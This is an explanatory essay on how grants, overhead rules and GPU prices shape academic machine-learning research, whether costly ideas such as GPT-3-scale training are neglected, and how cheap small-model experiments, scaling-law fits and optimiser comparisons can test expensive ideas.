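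Grants pay most easily for costs that a professor can list before the work begins, such as a student's stipend, a machine with a quoted price or a trip to a conference. An experiment that somebody thinks of two years later is harder to budget for. If a small test makes a large one look worthwhile, the professor may need to get permission to move money within the budget or write a new proposal.

Overhead rules can also make renting computers more expensive than buying them. Universities add a percentage to many grant costs to pay for buildings, electricity and administration. American federal rules exclude large equipment purchases from this charge. Many universities apply it to cloud services, though some have exempted them. At a university that charges 60%, $50,000 of cloud computing would take $80,000 from the grant, while a $50,000 machine would take $50,000. The university still has to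 power and house the machine, so buying isn't always cheaper for the institution.

The White House wants to limit this overhead to 15% on grants from the National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research. Harvard University's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026) notes that the administration is trying again despite court injunctions and a ban by Congress. If the limit took effect, universities would have less money for the buildings and support staff that shared clusters need.

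NSF's future budget is also uncertain. The White House requested $4 billion for 2027, down 54% from the $8.75 billion that Congress approved for 2026. The American Institute of Physics reports that the administration expects to make far fewer awards as a result. Congress soundly rejected a similar request the year before. This time, a House subcommittee recommended $7 billion, which would still be a 20% cut, according to FABBS's *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026). A professor who expects fewer grants has reason to be careful about promising a new student five years of support.

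Awards of computing time usually don't pay for staff, so the professor has to find them separately. According to UKRI's notices, neither kind of AIRR award provides funding. A group could therefore win 100,000 GPU-hours and have nobody free to use them in the six months allowed. The project lead on a Gateway award must have a contract with their organisation that outlasts the project, and an academic who leads a larger award must be at lecturer level or equivalent. An independent student with a good idea may therefore need a senior colleague to apply for them.

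Universities find it especially hard to hire experienced engineers who can run large training jobs. Grants usually last only a few years, so they are poorly suited to funding permanent posts, and companies pay much more. *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024) puts the average American computer science professor's salary at $113,000, compared with total pay of $335,000 for AI research scientists at companies such as Meta. Groups often leave the engineering to doctoral students, who then have less time for their own experiments and take their knowledge with them when they graduate.

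### Are people scarcer than GPUs?

In a survey published in April 2023, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) asked more than 400 AI researchers what limited their work. Respondents named talent more often than compute as important to a project's success, as a priority for extra money and as a limit on which projects they took on. They also rejected projects for lack of data more often than for lack of compute. Academics reported using about as much hardware as researchers in companies, though they spent less on it. Most academics did not see compute as a major reason to leave for industry.

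This finding contradicts the common view that a lack of GPUs is the main thing holding academics back, but there are good reasons to doubt that it fully holds today. CSET's report came out a few months after ChatGPT. In the papers from the eight conferences, the share about large pretrained models rose from 2% in 2022 to 35% in 2024, so many researchers have since moved to work that can use more computing. Survey answers can also hide the problem, because a professor who gave up on pretraining years ago may no longer think of compute as a limit if all of the group's current projects fit on four GPUs. CSET did find that people who used more compute worried more about not having enough.

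AI agents may also have made people's time less of a limit. If an agent can write and run the code for a plausible workshop paper in a few hours, as Raffel reports, a student can start many more experiments, each of which needs GPUs. Someone still has to choose good questions and check the results, so agents probably save more time on routine programming than on scientific judgement.

Still, for an ordinary project, people probably remain the larger cost. The surveyed papers on large pretrained models had a median of four real contributors and took a median of 123 days. Running four GPUs constantly for 123 days would cost about $24,000 at two dollars per GPU-hour. Employing four doctoral students full time over the same period would cost around $80,000. Most contributors surely worked part time, but the GPUs were probably idle some of the time too. If a professor running a project like this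 got another $60,000, a student would often be more useful than more GPUs.

Extra students would not help much with the large reading-order experiment. Its $1.6 million cost would pay for about 27 years of doctoral study, but 27 students with four GPUs each still couldn't train the big models in a reasonable time. A funder might sensibly prefer to pay for the 27 years anyway, since the students could produce dozens of smaller results. The better choice depends on what the large experiment would reveal, so a general survey can't settle it.

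The ICML 2026 position paper *Machine Learning Community Must Treat Compute Inequality as a First-Class Research Problem* argues that access to compute affects which questions people ask and which results they can reproduce. It proposes benchmark tracks for low-compute work, simple baselines required in every paper, and standard reporting of compute and energy. These measures would make small experiments easier to publish and large ones easier to compare with methods that use less compute. That would help groups with good students but little hardware, although it would not give them more GPUs.

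The same paper disputes the view that cheaper hardware and occasional cloud credits will solve the problem without such changes. Purchases announced around the time Klyman and colleagues wrote give this some support. In the week that Princeton announced it would buy 300 H100 GPUs, Meta announced it would buy 350,000. Cheaper GPUs would let both buy more, so Princeton could run bigger experiments and still be just as far behind. The gap matters a great deal to a group trying to compete with the largest models, but much less to one that needs only enough GPUs to answer its own question.

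CSET warned of almost the opposite, that large amounts of public compute could widen the gap among academics if most of it went to those who already use a lot. The American requirement for experience at scale and the Canadian shortcut for existing users both carry this risk, while the British preference for first-time users tends to reduce it. CSET recommended that policymakers combine computing with support for training and hiring. For a group with no engineer, a few months of help from someone who has run large training jobs could be more useful than another 10,000 GPU-hours.

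## Whether expensive ideas are under-explored

An idea is under-explored if researchers test it less than its expected scientific value and cost would justify. The $1.6 million test of reading order needs more GPU-hours than most academics will ever get, but that alone doesn't make the idea under-explored, because the answer may not be worth $1.6 million.

### What would count as neglect

The expected value of testing an idea is roughly p × V, where p is the chance that the idea works and V is the value of a success. If a success were worth $100 million and had a 5% chance, the test would be worth $5 million, and a field that refused to spend $1.6 million on it would be making a mistake. Nobody knows p or V in advance, so evidence that expensive ideas are under-explored has to come from later outcomes, such as an idea that succeeded years after researchers could first have afforded to test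 it, or one that brought a very high return when someone finally paid for the test.

Both kinds of evidence exaggerate how neglected expensive ideas are, because people remember the ones that worked. Suppose a field pays for 20 tests at $1.6 million each, and one produces a result worth $100 million. The field gets back about three times what it spent, but anyone who looks only at the success will see a return of more than 60 times and wonder why nobody paid for the test sooner. Some delay is also sensible because computing gets cheaper. If its price halved every two years, the cost of the large reading-order experiment would fall from $1.6 million to $400,000 in four years, although the field would have to wait that long for the answer.

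Citation data show no sign that ordinary papers would gain much from more computing power. Chen and colleagues found that papers using much more hardware ranked only slightly higher in citations. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* also found only a modest link between citations and the number of GPUs, though it found a stronger one with total computing speed. These results are averages over papers that mostly used a few GPUs, so they would not reveal a rare idea that works only at a scale none of those papers tried.

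### The bet on GPT-3

The best historical case that expensive ideas are neglected is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. OpenAI otherwise changed little, using a 2018 design trained on internet text. But GPT-3 could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without further training or a mechanism built specially for this.

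The best-known account of why other laboratories hadn't tried it is *The Scaling Hypothesis*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern. Money was apparently not the obstacle. Gwern puts the cost of training at about $5 million and the compute at about 3 × 10²³ operations, roughly half of what one of the large reading-order models would need. That was only about twice the compute of AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that Google's DeepMind had trained by 2017.

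Gwern's explanation is that the other laboratories didn't believe in scale. DeepMind expected to build intelligence by finding the right algorithm for each ability. Google Brain preferred work with a practical use in the near future. OpenAI was smaller than DeepMind and couldn't beat it with the same approach, so it had less to lose from an unusual bet. Gwern quotes Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, as saying that the ideas already existed and that, once there was enough data and compute, the missing piece was "conviction".

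OpenAI did have some evidence to go on. A scaling law is a fitted curve that predicts a model's performance from its size, its data and its compute. For GPT-3, Gwern uses

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

where L is the model's average error in predicting text and C is its compute, measured in days of running at 10¹⁵ operations a second. By this formula, ten times the compute lowers the error by about 10%. The curve does not show which new abilities a lower error will bring, and Gwern knows of nobody who predicted GPT-3's abilities in numbers beforehand.

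Many researchers were unimpressed by GPT-3 even after seeing its results. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written two years later, Gwern recalls "much scoffing" at the waste of training such a large model for moderate gains on benchmarks. Five months after GPT-3's release was announced, nobody else had announced a model of the same general type larger than Microsoft's Turing-NLG, which had 17 billion parameters and predated GPT-3.

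Training a model as large as GPT-3 seems to have been a neglected idea, but probably for only a few years. The Transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, dates from 2017, so the delay was about three years at most. Gwern thinks an older type of network would probably have worked too, which would make the delay longer, but admits that training it would have cost much more. Other companies were also increasing model size in steps. The largest models had grown from 1.5 billion to 17 billion parameters in about a year, and another year at that pace would have reached GPT-3's size. Microsoft and Nvidia trained a model three times as large as GPT-3 in 2021, and Google did the same in 2022. They may have moved faster because OpenAI had shown that training at this scale worked.

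Gwern also writes little about how uncertain the bet was. Gwern had suspected that the gains from scale were already slowing, and lists good reasons for doubt, such as that a model might need more text than exists. The bet is still easy to defend on expected value. If success was worth $10 billion, a one-in-2,000 chance would have justified spending $5 million. But a laboratory that accepted this argument would have had to fund many other long shots too, and Gwern's history does not list the expensive ones that failed.

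Believing in scale would not have been enough without engineers, either. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), a practitioner's note on training models, argues that people now treat the benefits of scale as almost trivial, even though getting them takes a lot of unwritten know-how. Gwern partly concedes this, warning readers never to underestimate the tweaking involved.

The main problem with applying the GPT-3 example to academia is that the laboratories that passed up the idea were rich companies. Their researchers had the GPUs and didn't need three papers to get a job. The case shows that experts can undervalue an expensive idea, but it doesn't show that a university group with $5 million would have chosen this one. A funder who gave academics more compute in 2018 might well have paid for many projects that reviewers at the time found more sensible.

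### Who trains large models now

Since the early 2010s, academics have largely stopped building the biggest models. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson et al., 2024) used a database of about 650 notable models and counted those that had advanced the state of the art, mattered historically or received very many citations. Of the quarter that used the most compute compared with other models of the same period, academic groups built about 65% in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, companies working alone built about 81%.

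The retreat was milder in published papers. Besiroglu and colleagues used the public catalogue OpenAlex to study about 1.2 million publications from 2012 to 2021 in the 25 largest areas of machine learning. They counted words in the abstracts that suggest heavy computing, such as "GPU", "billion" and "large-scale". When these words became 10% more common in an area, the share of its papers from purely academic teams fell by 1.73% on average, and by 2.76% in language modelling. At the average rate, a 50% rise would mean a fall of about 9%.

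The word counts are a rough measure, since the list also includes "size", "memory" and "months", which often appear in research that needs little compute. The direction of cause is uncertain too. Companies may have moved into language and vision because they could sell the results, and then applied their GPUs to those fields.

More recent figures show an even wider gap in building models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 95 notable models in 2025. Academics built one of these on their own and five with companies. But academics still write most of the papers, including most of those about large pretrained models.

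| Output | Academia | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| Notable models, 2025 | 1 | 87 |
| Papers on large pretrained models at eight conferences, 2022 to 2024 | 4,851 | 1,425 |
| Share of all AI papers in computer science, 2024 | 68% | 11% |

Academics can write so much about large models because they study ones that companies have already trained. Google released the language model BERT for anyone to use in 2018, and Besiroglu and colleagues counted 20 NeurIPS papers studying it in 2019 and 65 in 2021. In the study of eight conferences, 49% of the papers on large pretrained models looked at how finished models behave or run, and another 36% adapted them. Models from Meta's Llama family, which anyone can download, appeared most often.

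Academics may also have less influence over research that needs a lot of compute. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) classed 642 papers, 512 of them academic, as needing heavy computing and found that these papers cited academic work less than other papers did. Part of the difference may arise simply because researchers cite the company that made the model they used.

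Companies such as Google test some expensive ideas, so a shrinking academic share doesn't in itself show that those ideas are neglected. The decline matters most for questions that companies have little reason to study. As examples, Besiroglu and colleagues suggest models for neglected tropical diseases or for languages with few speakers online, and risky research that combines methods from different fields. They don't measure how many such projects went undone, so their examples are only plausible places to look for neglected ideas.

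### Too much of one expensive idea

Several critics think the field has the opposite problem and spends far too much on scale. Some argue that a technology can win early and then become hard to leave, even if another would have been better. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) compares deep learning, the training of large neural networks, with the petrol engine and the QWERTY keyboard. Companies made GPUs for video games, and the chips happened to suit deep learning. Klinger and colleagues call this kind of luck the "hardware lottery", a term they take from the computer scientist Sara Hooker. Deep learning's successes then attracted money for more data and better hardware, which made it still more attractive.

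To check whether research was actually narrowing, they collected the 1.84 million papers posted on arXiv up to August 2020 and picked out those on AI. Software grouped the words in the abstracts into topics, and the team kept 557 of them. They calculated diversity in several ways. One measure is essentially

D = Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

where pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of two different topics, dᵢⱼ is how rarely the two appear in the same papers, and the sum covers every pair in both orders. Two completely unrelated topics (d = 1) with half the papers each give a diversity of 0.5. If one topic has 90% of the papers, diversity falls to 0.18.

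Klinger and colleagues found that the diversity of AI research had stagnated in recent years, although the number of papers had grown enormously. Research involving companies was less diverse and more influential than academic research. It concentrated on deep learning that needs a lot of data and compute, with less work on other methods, health uses or the effects of AI on society.

The data end before ChatGPT, but *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) also finds that computer science papers have grown more alike, measured by how much their key terms differ from one another. Diversity stayed almost flat in physics and mathematics. The study attributes the change in computer science to researchers gathering around deep learning and generative AI, and notes that much of the similarity between papers comes from their format.

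These studies give stronger evidence that research is concentrated than that the concentration is wasteful. If deep learning is the best method for most problems, researchers should move to it, and measured diversity will fall or stagnate as they do. A field with 10% of its researchers on each of ten methods would score very well on diversity even if nine of the methods were useless.

Hooker's own criticism is about what models gain from scale. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) describes whether bigger is always better as a decades-old debate in computer science. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026) summarises her later paper, *On the slow death of scaling*, whose examples include Llama-3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that beats the older Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. Hooker's later paper also argues that scaling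 laws reliably predict a model's error during pretraining but not its performance on useful tasks.

This is good evidence that better methods and data can make up for having far fewer parameters. It is weaker evidence that low-compute research can replace high-compute research, because a model with few parameters can still take a great deal of compute to train. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb for pretraining, that took 7 × 10²³ operations, more than twice as many as GPT-3. Falcon 180B used about five times as many operations as Llama-3 8B, so the smaller model did save compute, but few university groups could have trained either one.

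Data can make a similar difference among newer models. According to Stanford HAI, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 but gets comparable results on several benchmarks because its data was carefully selected and cleaned. Reading order also concerns how to use data, so results like this make it a little more promising.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, make a different complaint in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*: "homogeneity kills research". They accept that shared tools and benchmarks naturally draw researchers to language models, but think this leaves better designs undiscovered. They prefer world models, which learn how an environment changes so that a system can plan ahead. Such a model would predict a compact description of what happens next, instead of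 every word or pixel.

Part of their case against language models is that errors build up. If each new word has a chance e of going wrong, an answer of n words stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With a 1% error rate, that is 37% for 100 words and under 1% for 500. But the formula assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model can never recover from one. Coding agents can recover from mistakes by running a program, seeing it fail and fixing it.

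LeCun and his co-authors agree with the "bitter lesson", computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that methods which make good use of more computing tend to beat those built on expert knowledge. A convincing test of world models against language models would therefore probably be expensive too. Their complaint is partly that an expensive idea is under-explored, since a field can spend too much on one high-compute idea and too little on others. The critics and the people who want more academic compute agree more than they seem to, as long as academics don't use the extra GPUs to build slightly worse versions of what companies already have.

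### Results that companies keep

Some ideas that look untested may have been tried inside a company. For example, every laboratory that trains a large model must choose an order for its training text, and some have surely compared several orders. If one found that the order makes no difference, it might have had no reason to publish the result.

Companies share less of their work than academics do. Besiroglu and colleagues examined 94 NeurIPS papers from 2018 to 2021 that introduced a new model. About 81% of the purely academic teams released their code, and the researchers estimated with a statistical model that about 49% of purely industrial teams did. Companies are now much more secretive about the leading models. The makers of 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 did not release the training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters or the amount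 of training data for several of their largest models. Six of the 100 most cited AI papers of 2024 came from companies, down from 19 in 2022, although the ranking of recent papers can still change.

So the published literature probably makes expensive ideas look more neglected than they are, and outsiders can't easily tell by how much. Results that companies keep secret have little value to academics, because nobody outside the company can check them and they don't stop anyone from repeating the experiment. A funder deciding whether to pay $1.6 million for the reading-order test might reasonably ask people at companies first. Hearing informally that a company had tried it could save the funder the money, but would be a weak reason to abandon the idea, since the company may have tried it only once.

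### How quickly good ideas spread

A more general reason to doubt that expensive ideas are neglected comes from finance. Obvious opportunities for profit tend not to last because somebody takes them, and research may work similarly. When Google released BERT, researchers rushed to apply it to every obvious language problem, and according to this argument the easy papers were gone by mid-2019. So if an idea is fairly obvious and the tools for it have existed for at least three years, most likely either somebody has tried it or it doesn't work.

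This argument is a sensible warning to a student with a clever idea in an unfamiliar field. But it includes exceptions for ideas that need rare combinations of knowledge and for ideas that need data and resources few people have, such as high-compute ideas.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each group that can afford a certain test has a 1% chance of trying it in any year. If 1,000 groups can afford it, somebody will almost certainly try it within the year. If only ten can, there is a 90% chance that nobody will, and the average wait is about ten years. In practice the wait could be even longer, because the ten groups may share the same opinions, as Gwern thinks most of the large laboratories did before GPT-3.

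The history of statistics suggests that researchers can take decades to adopt an idea even when it needs little compute. Markov chain Monte Carlo is a way of estimating quantities that are too hard to calculate exactly, by taking a long series of random steps and averaging the results. Physicists invented it in the early 1950s. A leading statistics journal published a more general version in 1970, and some computer scientists used it in the early 1980s. But Bayesian statisticians, who constantly face such calculations, took it up only around 1990. A much faster variant appeared in physics in 1987, but most statisticians ignored it until after 2010.

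Error-correcting codes, which protect messages from noise, had a similar delay. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 how efficient such codes could be in theory. Robert Gallager invented low-density parity-check codes in the early 1960s, but for years textbooks said that no practical code was likely to get close to Shannon's limit. In 1996, David MacKay and Radford Neal showed that a slight variation on Gallager's codes came very close. These and related codes are now widely used.

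Slow computers may explain part of the delay in the 1960s, but hardly all of it in the 1980s. Few people knew both what the physicists' method could do and what the statisticians needed. It was also easier to publish another small variation on a familiar method than to learn an unfamiliar one. Cheaper computing wouldn't have solved either problem.

Neural networks are a more recent example. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, ran on two gaming GPUs that sold for about $500 each. Gwern stresses how few people believed in such networks at the time. In 1998, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec noted that supercomputers powerful enough for AI would exist long before anyone let AI researchers use them, because physics simulations had priority.

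These cases are successes too, so they don't show how often old, untried ideas are good. But they do rule out the strongest version of the market argument. If researchers can overlook a useful method for 30 years that costs almost nothing to test, there is no reason to assume they have checked every idea that costs $1 million to test.

### Safety research from outside

Questions about the safety of large models can be out of reach for reasons other than the price of computing. Besiroglu and colleagues argue that academics are well placed to look for risks in company models because they don't depend on selling those models. They cite a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. One of its authors, Timnit Gebru, lost her job at Google in a dispute over the paper, although Google called her departure a resignation. Companies have reasons to test their own models, since customers want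 reliable ones, but the pressure to do so is weaker because customers and regulators find many AI risks hard to judge.

When OpenAI released GPT-3, outsiders could use it only through an API, which let their programs send text to the model on OpenAI's computers and receive replies. A researcher could ask thousands of questions and record any false or harmful answers. But because OpenAI kept the model's parameters private, nobody outside could examine the calculations behind an answer, retrain the model to see whether an unwanted behavior would go away, or check when in training the behavior had appeared, no matter how many GPU-hours they had.

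Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, made the first two kinds of study possible. A student with four GPUs can now trace which parts of a small Llama model are active when it gives a false answer, or fine-tune the model on a few hundred examples and test whether it still refuses dangerous requests. Because Meta paid for the pretraining, a student can answer in a semester a question that would once have needed a company's budget.

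The third kind of study, which traces where a behaviour came from, requires the training data and copies of the model saved during training, as well as the finished parameters. Pythia and Olmo provide both, but most open-weight models provide neither. Outsiders still can't examine the internals of the most capable models, which is a serious gap if some risks appear only in those models. An API was the most common way to release a notable model in 2025, used for 45 of the 95. Besiroglu and colleagues recommend giving selected researchers deeper access under agreed rules, which would let them study such a model without the company publishing it.

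Compute becomes the obstacle again when the question is about pretraining. For example, a group might want to know whether removing weapon-building instructions from the training text makes a model safer. It would need two matching models, one trained with those instructions and one without, and would have to train them itself unless someone else already had. A group with four A100s could train two models of Pythia's one-billion-parameter size in about five weeks. But models that small may be unable to give useful help with a weapon whatever they were trained on, in which case the comparison would show no difference.

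## When a small experiment can test an expensive idea

Small models may not answer the question about weapon-building instructions, but researchers can learn a good deal about many other ideas from a small experiment that costs a few hundred dollars. To judge whether such an experiment is worth running, a researcher needs to know what the full test would cost and how likely a small result is to hold at full size.

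### What a training run costs

The rule C ≈ 6 × N × D comes from counting arithmetic operations. For each token, a model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. The earlier figure of 83 hours for a one-billion-parameter model is based on 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a realistic rate for an H100, which can in theory do about 10¹⁵. At that rate, a run with seven billion parameters and 140 billion tokens, which needs 5.9 × 10²¹ operations, takes about 4,100 hours. That is 170 days on one GPU, or three weeks on eight.

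Renting an H100 now usually costs more than $2 an hour. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) gives a median advertised price of $3.92 in November, although one provider charged $1.79. Customers often pay less than the advertised price. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) takes its $2.74 figure from an index of completed rentals from specialist GPU companies in mid-October. The table uses both the median advertised price and the completed-rental price.

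| Model and training text | H100 hours | At $2.74 an hour | At $3.92 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million parameters, 2 billion tokens | 0.8 | $2 | $3 |
| 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 83 | $230 | $330 |
| 7 billion parameters, 140 billion tokens | 4,100 | $11,200 | $16,000 |
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 408,000 | $1.1 million | $1.6 million |

The last row is the price of one large model, so the full reading-order experiment would cost $3.2 million at the higher rate. Waiting for prices to fall may not help much. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* puts the H100 at $6.62 an hour in late 2023 and about $2.80 by July 2025, with little change by March 2026. Scott (2026), in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*, reports that the cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four types of GPU by 17% to 21%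 in October.

Every model in the table is trained on 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest error for a given amount of compute. Small tests are attractive mainly because, at a fixed ratio, training compute rises with the square of the model's size, so a model a tenth as big needs a hundredth of the compute.

The formula covers only one successful run. The actual total also includes crashed runs, repeats and the search for good settings. Khandelwal and colleagues found that a poorly configured run can take more than twice as long.

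### What a cheap result is worth

Suppose a group has 20 ideas for better training, and two of them would improve a seven-billion-parameter model. Testing all 20 at that size would cost $320,000, plus the cost of one ordinary model for comparison. The group could first try each idea on a one-billion-parameter model for $330 each. If a good idea passes the small test 80% of the time and a bad one passes 20% of the time, about five ideas pass. Testing those at full size brings the total to about $90,000, again plus the comparison model, and the group finds an average of 1.6 of the two good ideas.

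If good and bad ideas each passed half the time, the small tests would be useless. The group would spend about $167,000 and find one good idea on average, which is no better than picking ten ideas at random. The value of a small experiment therefore depends on how much more often good ideas pass than bad ones, and researchers can increase that difference in several ways.

### Fitting a curve to several small runs

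A comparison at one small model size can't show whether a method's advantage grows or shrinks with scale. If researchers train models at several sizes with each method, they can fit a scaling law to each and see whether the curves converge or separate.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, used such curves to compare how much progress between 2019 and 2025 came from better training text and how much came from better model recipes. They paired model recipes and public text collections from different years, then trained the combinations at five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations. At each budget, they tried several model sizes to find the best one. For the curves, they trained at least three copies from different random starting points.

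They then asked how much less compute a newer recipe needed to match an older one's benchmark score. If the old recipe needs 10¹⁹ operations and the new one needs 2 × 10¹⁸, that is a fivefold gain. By this measure, better text gave a 12-fold gain over the six years, and better models gave a 3.7-fold gain.

The largest of these runs would take about seven hours on an H100 and cost $27. A student could compare two reading orders in the same way, using five compute budgets, three model sizes at each budget and three repeats. Those 90 runs would take about 182 GPU-hours and cost $710. The actual cost would be higher because very small models leave part of a GPU idle. Even so, the experiment would cost about as much as training a single pair of one-billion-parameter models, and it would show how any advantage changes over a hundredfold range of compute.

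The measurements have to be precise, because error falls very slowly as compute rises. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that if error is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is compute, a 2% change in error corresponds to a 40% change in compute. A reading order that saved 10% of the compute would lower the error by only half a percent, which is easy to mistake for chance.

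Scaling laws can also fail outside the range that researchers measured. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found smooth trends across six orders of magnitude, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). They advised using extra compute mainly to train bigger models and less to train on more text. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) cite later work that traced the error partly to the small models in the 2020 study. The two approaches are about equally efficient at the sizes Kaplan's team tested. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at the scale of 2023 models, switching to the newer approach was equivalent to having 3.7 times as much compute.

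### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

A fair comparison requires good settings for both methods, but trying dozens of settings on a very large model is too expensive. The most important setting is usually the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each update. The best learning rate for a small model is often wrong for a bigger one. *YuLan-Mini* (2024), which describes the development of a small open model, reports that training was still unstable when settings from a 50-million-parameter test model were used at full size.

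Maximal update parametrisation (muP) is a set of rules for adjusting training settings as a model gets wider, meaning that each layer has more numbers in it. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) showed how to use muP to carry settings from small models to large ones.

muP lowers the learning rate of a model's inner layers as they get wider. Each output of a layer is a sum over all of the layer's inputs. With Adam, one update moves every parameter by roughly the learning rate η, and these movements tend to push the sum in the same direction. One update therefore changes the output of a layer with d inputs by about η × d. If d doubles and η stays the same, the output changes twice as much and training can become unstable. To prevent this, muP makes η proportional to 1/d. A group that finds that a learning rate of 0.004 works best at a width of 256 would use 0.0005 at a width of 2,048. muP also adjusts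 the model's random starting values.

A group could try 36 combinations of settings on a 100-million-parameter model for about $120, then train the large model once. However, *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites evidence that this method works mainly early in training, unless researchers also adjust weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks the parameters. Good settings make it less likely that a good idea fails because of a bad learning rate, but they don't guarantee that the idea will work at scale.

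### Starting from an open model

Fine-tuning an open seven-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens takes about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations, or less than 20 minutes on an H100, and costs little more than a dollar. This makes it practical to study behaviour that smaller models don't have. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that training models to reason at length would probably have been a waste of time at GPT-2's size but became very important for much larger models.

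The student with the two reading orders could continue training an open seven-billion-parameter model on a billion new tokens, once in each order, for about $115 a run. A difference between the two resulting models would show that order can matter late in training. If there were no difference, order might still matter early in training, when a model learns basic patterns that the downloaded one has already learned.

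### Public speed contests

In a speed-training contest, entrants try to reach a fixed level of performance in the least time on the same hardware. Entrants in the NanoGPT speedrun, for example, train a small language model to a set error on eight H100s. Even a 45-minute run, about as long as the original program took, costs less than $25.

Contests are useful because competitors have a strong reason to improve the existing record before adding anything new, so a researcher who tests an idea against the record is comparing it with a well-tuned program. Others can easily check the result, and a student can get public credit for a small improvement without writing a paper.

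Entrants may find tricks that work only for the contest's model. AlgoPerf, a competition for optimisers (the rules that turn a model's errors into changes to its parameters), reduces this risk by using several different training tasks. Muon, an optimiser that became known through the NanoGPT speedrun, has also done well outside it. A variant of Muon trained Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters.

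### Gains that shrink with size

Researchers still disagree about how much Muon helps larger models. Many papers have claimed that a new optimiser trains models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared ten alternatives with AdamW on models from 100 million to 1.2 billion parameters in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. They found that a common version of AdamW used a poor learning rate. Changing only the learning rate made training up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model, so some of the claimed gains came mostly from comparing new optimisers with a poorly tuned AdamW.

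After careful tuning, the best optimisers were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models, but only about 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion parameters. A group that tested the optimiser Muon only at 100 million parameters would have greatly overestimated how much compute it saves in larger models.

By contrast, when Qiu and colleagues adjusted the settings with muP and a matching rule for weight decay, Muon and two similar optimisers stayed about 1.4 times as fast from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Without these adjustments, the advantage quickly disappeared. They suspect that poorly chosen settings explain many of the disappointing results at scale. Settings may be part of the explanation, but Wen and colleagues' lowest figure comes from models trained on eight times the usual amount of text per parameter, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable.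 Neither experiment tested models much larger than a billion parameters.

Hardware can also change how optimisers rank. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov and colleagues (2025) found that an optimiser called MARS beat Muon, while Wen and colleagues found the reverse. Wen's team thinks the main reason is that the other group's most carefully tuned runs processed far fewer tokens per update, which suits a machine with only a few GPUs. Semenov and colleagues also found that some simpler optimisers beat AdamW on small models when each update processed many tokens, but lost this advantage on larger models.

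Stopping a run early to save money is also risky. Researchers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, and Wen and colleagues saw the ranking of optimisers change as this happened. A student who stops halfway could therefore pick the wrong optimiser.

The same problem may affect research on training text. Patel and Han suspect that strict filtering helps small models most, because they have little capacity to waste. A larger model needs so much text that strict filtering could force its developers to repeat documents dozens of times, which works worse than using more text of lower quality. Their experiments were too small to test this.

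### Gains that grow with size

Other ideas look weak in a small model and become much more valuable in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues wanted to explain an estimate that better methods had made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern components from a small Transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed. For most components, the compute needed less than doubled.

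They then compared Transformers with the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the compute of a modern Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach the higher level they tested. They extended the curves to the compute of 2023 models and estimated that switching from LSTMs to early Transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. Together with the better balance between model size and text, the switch accounted for 88% of the efficiency gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

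The reason is that error fell faster with compute for Transformers. If the old method's error falls as C^(−a) and the new one's as C^(−b), the new method's advantage grows in proportion to

C^(1 − a/b)

Small errors in the curves lead to large errors in the forecast. With invented values of a = 0.08 and b = 0.10, the advantage grows by a factor of 1.6 for every tenfold increase in compute, so a gain of 2 in a small experiment would become a gain of 20 with 100,000 times the compute. If b were actually 0.09, the gain would reach only about 7.

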